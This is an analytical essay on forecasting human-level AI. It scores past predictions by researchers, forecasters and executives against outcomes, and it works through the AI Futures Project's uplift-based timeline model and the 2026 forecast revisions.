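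The AAAI's question used the phrase "scaling up current AI approaches", which could mean larger text predictors or everything the labs were doing in early 2025, including reinforcement learning. The question didn't mention dates, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2030 through some new method. People also chose whether to take part, so the 76% may not hold for AI researchers in general.

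The survey, from March 2025, also predates GPT-5, the saturation of FrontierMath and every proof of 2026. Nobody appears to have asked the question again since. The answers to the much larger survey with the 2047 median date from 2023. Sarma and colleagues point out that its median was 13 years earlier than in a survey just one year before. Expert opinion can change that fast, so the answers from March 2025 are weak evidence of what the same people would say now.

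### Never, not yet, or later

| Kind of objection | Who makes it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Never by this route | Sutton, along with LeCun | A system built on a language model that keeps learning from its own experience in the world |
| Not without a further idea | Chollet, Marcus, Patel, Karpathy | Efficient learning on unscreened tasks, reliability in unfamiliar situations, months of learning on one job |
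| Later than the trend suggests | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, about effects; Patel and Karpathy, about dates | Firms and public services reorganizing within a few years |

The AAAI majority could belong in either of the first two rows, because the question they were asked didn't distinguish between the two. Marcus used to fit the first row better, but he now describes Astra's use of symbols as a vindication, so his remaining doubt is about how far it extends.

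The middle row is more compatible with the extrapolation than it sounds, because the long trend already depends on developers finding a further idea every few years, as they did with reasoning training in 2024. Chollet, Patel and Karpathy could all be right that something is missing, and human-level AI could still arrive roughly on schedule if somebody finds it in time. We can't tell from the trend line whether anyone will, because continual learning may be a much harder problem than the ones developers have solved so far.

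## How have past extrapolations and past doubts turned out?

Many forecasts about language models have now reached their target dates. Optimists' and doubters' predictions can be scored the same way if they name something checkable, by seeing whether it happened by the stated date. If the prediction was a number, the comparison is whether the real figure was higher or lower. A claim that models will never do something is refuted the first time a model does it, and until then it remains open.

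### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes to forecasters for predicting scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so nearly four years of expected progress took less than one. The forecasters were slightly too optimistic about a different kind of test, which measures how well image classifiers handle deliberately misleading inputs.

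In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) gave it 2.3%, but it happened in July 2025.

Forecasts from the past two years were also mostly too low, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd scores his own predictions alongside those of experts, superforecasters and the public. He was more optimistic than most, but progress in mathematics and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro was still much faster than he predicted.

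| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
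| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last error is the largest, at 28 years, and it came from people who had published at the field's top conferences. Todd gave the same event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and coming up with new ideas.

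One exception was the forecast for SWE-bench Verified in a survey at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI analyzes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Respondents expected the best score at the end of the year to be 88%, but the best model got 81%. That benchmark was already close to its ceiling. The annual State of AI Report has a mixed record on a broader range of questions, not all of them about test scores. Of its 69 year-ahead forecasts since 2018, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

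Todd attributes his errors to an assumption that sounded prudent in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra made a similar compromise, then overcorrected. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that METR's longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) recounts that the model also solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Cotra then guessed that the horizon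 would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

METR's November figure was about 40 hours. At the recent pace, it would reach roughly 50 hours by the end of the year, twice her January forecast and half her revised one. METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, so this score is provisional.

Mechanically extrapolating the trend would have been more accurate than either guess. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and METR had published three candidate doubling times by a few weeks later.

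| Doubling time | Prediction for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months (the whole period since 2019) | 17 hours |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 37 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 91 hours |

The middle line came very close, but nobody had a strong reason in January to prefer it to the other two. Choosing which period to extrapolate from took judgment, and a wrong choice would have put the forecast off by more than a factor of two within a year.

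At least one forecaster also underestimated how much easy verification helps AIs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the forecaster had expected time horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be about twenty, and could be over a hundred.

### How AI 2027 has fared

The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, which is led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a fictional leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year. Their median dates, by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later because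 their forecasts had a long tail of late dates.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the group's own scenario by pace, where 100% means events are keeping to its schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. The overall grade was about 65%. The group had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The grade for coding time horizons was either 104% or 66%, because the curve the group originally published contained an error and did not match its model.

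By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Some of that rise came about because the group had dropped the old mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed badly. Revenue, however, did run well above the scenario. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September, compared with $38 billion for the leading company in the scenario.

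The political predictions did worse. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritizes computing power, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds no sign of this. The update also doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have reached the level of security that the fictional company has in the scenario.

In the scenario, coding automation arrives about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take $21/0.65 \approx 32$ months, which means the end of 2027. At 75%, it would take 28 months, or August 2027. These dates assume that the scenario, having been roughly right about revenue and benchmarks, will also be roughly right about what follows from them, which nobody has been able to check so far.

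### What executives predicted

In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this forecast as a miss. If Amodei's account of coding at the biggest AI firms in June 2026 is accurate, the forecast was more late than wrong. This case fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever a company leader promises in six months tends to take six to eighteen months.

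The Ledger is a small site that tracks only the most publicized forecasts, so its score of one hit in five means little. But the one hit was about a specific test, a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad, while three of the misses were about jobs or general ability. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year. Agents did spread in 2025, so whether Altman's forecast missed depends on what counts as joining the workforce.

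Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI", its term for something like a country of geniuses, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction in terms that can be checked and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. The deadline is still a few months away, so the forecast is unresolved.

### What the doubters predicted

Yann LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. His reason was that no text explains this. ChatGPT's models answered questions of this kind correctly about a year later.

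Gary Marcus has made more predictions, and his record is more mixed. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no robust fix for hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). He was right about both. That November he wrote that language models had reached diminishing returns, just as reasoning models were starting to raise the pace of progress on Epoch's index. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the sort of mathematics that AI would do in 2026, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

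| Doubt | Who and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A text-trained model will never learn that objects move with the table | LeCun, January 2022 | Failed in about a year |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall | Marcus, March 2022 | Failed |
| No AI will work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen by 2029 | Marcus, 2022 | Standing |
| Within five years nobody sensible will use models that write one token at a time | LeCun, March 2023 | Open until 2028, but going badly |
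| No GPT-5 success and no robust fix for hallucination in 2024 | Marcus, March 2024 | Right |
| Language models have reached diminishing returns | Marcus, November 2024 | Failed for products, partly right about larger text predictors |
| AI doing important new mathematics soon is fantasy | Marcus, July 2025 | Failed in about 14 months |

In 2022, Marcus offered Musk a bet that listed five things AI would be unable to do by 2029. One was working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and another was converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The prediction about proofs looks doubtful now that so many AI-written proofs come with Lean code, but the one about cooking still looks right for now. LeCun's examples of a ten-year-old who loads an unfamiliar dishwasher and a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours also seem to be beyond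 AI for now. Models have also continued to hallucinate over several generations, up to and including GPT-6 Astra.

This table can't give a reliable success rate, because people remember the doubts and wildly optimistic forecasts that failed spectacularly and forget the dull ones that came true. The pattern by subject is more informative. Doubts about what models can do in text, code or mathematics have tended to fail, often within two years, while doubts about physical tasks and reliability have mostly held.

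### Transistors, clock speeds and cars

Extrapolations of trends in older technologies have had very different outcomes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, used about six years of data on the number of components on a chip to project the next ten. He expected the number to double every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly the rate Moore predicted in 1975.

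Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, rose at about the same rate as transistor counts until the mid-2000s. Intel sold a 25-megahertz processor in 1989 and a 3.8-gigahertz one in 2004. At that pace chips would have passed 2,000 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at about 6. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage as they shrank the transistors, so faster switching produced more heat than they could remove. Transistor counts kept doubling, so extrapolations of them remained correct. But from about 2005 they were no longer a reliable guide to the speed of existing software, because an ordinary program no longer ran twice as fast on each new generation of chips unless someone rewrote it.

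Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations early on. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University computer steered a minivan for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. Twenty-five years later, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in one part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk had said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

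The remaining 1.8% took so long because human drivers are so safe. On the 1995 trip, a person had to steer for about one mile in 55. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death. The two figures differ by a factor of more than a million, or about 20 doublings, though a mile of human steering is a much milder failure than a death. A team that halved its failure rate every year would need about two decades to close that gap.

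Judged by the four conditions, transistor counts had a real trend and a cause that persisted, because a whole industry planned and paid for each next step. The cause of rising clock speeds did not persist, and the earlier trend showed no sign that it would end. Self-driving cars did not meet the fourth condition, because a long motorway trip tests few of the rare situations that a driver has to handle. Language models resemble the cars wherever a rare failure is serious and hard to undo. Much software work carries less of this risk, because a programmer can test the code before anyone relies on it.

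On the whole, the record supports extrapolating a measured quantity at its recent rate for about a year ahead. Forecasters who expected AI to return to an older, slower trend were repeatedly less accurate than that extrapolation. The record does not similarly support extrapolating to human-level AI. Forecasts of human-level AI have either failed, like Musk's, or have target dates still in the future, and if one had come true, the question would already be settled. The closest predictions with a track record are about AI doing whole jobs, and they have usually set dates that were too early.

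### How a model turns a trend into a date

Today's most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. The group used to extrapolate METR's time horizons to the point where AI could take over coding, but nobody knows how long a horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August the group switched its main method to one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The target is an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code.

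Suppose programmers now work $u_0$ times as fast as they would without AI, and the target requires $u^*$ times. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the part above 1 doubles every $D$ months. The wait is then

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u_0 - 1}.$$

Kokotajlo's August estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target uplift of 20. These give $5 \times \log_2 19$, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

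| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 months | early 2030 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Target of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Errors in the target hardly change the estimated wait, because the calculation uses the target's logarithm. The doubling time matters most, since the wait is proportional to it, but there is little evidence for its value. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, one of 4. Taken literally, this means a doubling every two months. The group lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model at the time was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of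 respect for more cautious colleagues.

Kokotajlo's full forecast in August put the arrival of the Automated Coder at November 2027. Eli Lifland, using the same model and data, forecast January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that it comes after 2070. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices.

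### What forecasters expect now

The group's forecast dates moved sharply in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Surpassing top experts is a higher bar than human-level AI, so their forecast for human-level AI would be at least as early.

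They published quickly, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and named METR's report as the biggest single influence. On a logarithmic scale, AI's 80% share of the doubling that METR estimated is $2^{0.8}$, about 1.7 times. At the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be $1.3^{0.8}$, about 1.2. That would not be surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, as Mowshowitz notes.

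Several simple extrapolations in the update give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model, which simulates many possible futures. The group kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7 times by November 2026. Even under Kokotajlo's August estimates, the most aggressive of the three, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures met that condition. Either something unlikely has happened or the model is wrong, and taking dates from the remaining futures assumes that the model is right. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

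Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. He points out that METR ruled out extra computing power as a major cause only for training, not for experiments, and that a sensible company would buy more for experiments as its researchers got faster. He also distrusts the uplift figures. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose its AI. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would trade 40% of headcount for frontier agents, which on the same assumptions implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

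His most important objection is to the step from automated AI research to AI that is better than experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as one more milestone for research to reach. People who expect later dates think progress in other fields will have to wait for data from those fields, and METR's report has no evidence for or against this. The project's assumption can change the date of human-level AI by more than any row in the table above, because if it is wrong, the uplift formula gives a date for something other than human-level AI.

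Other forecasts are later, and many are older.

| Source | Date of forecast | Target | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually every task | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Prediction markets and computing-power models | early 2026 | AGI, by various definitions | 2030s |
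| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The prediction-market figure comes from Sarma and colleagues, who also complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose methods work. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is newer than the 2023 survey, but its respondents answered in 2024, before nearly all the results that changed other people's minds. It includes the question whose median answer was 2054.

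Forecasters' own revisions are a reason to treat all these dates as uncertain. The AI Futures Project's timelines grew longer during 2025, and Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also reported a shift to later dates. Then Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April 2026, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records, and to November 2027 by August, a shift of about two years in roughly eight months. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they would already have made it. The successive moves to earlier dates suggest that the forecasters reacted too slowly in early 2026, and the reversal from 2025 suggests that they give a lot of weight to the latest few models.
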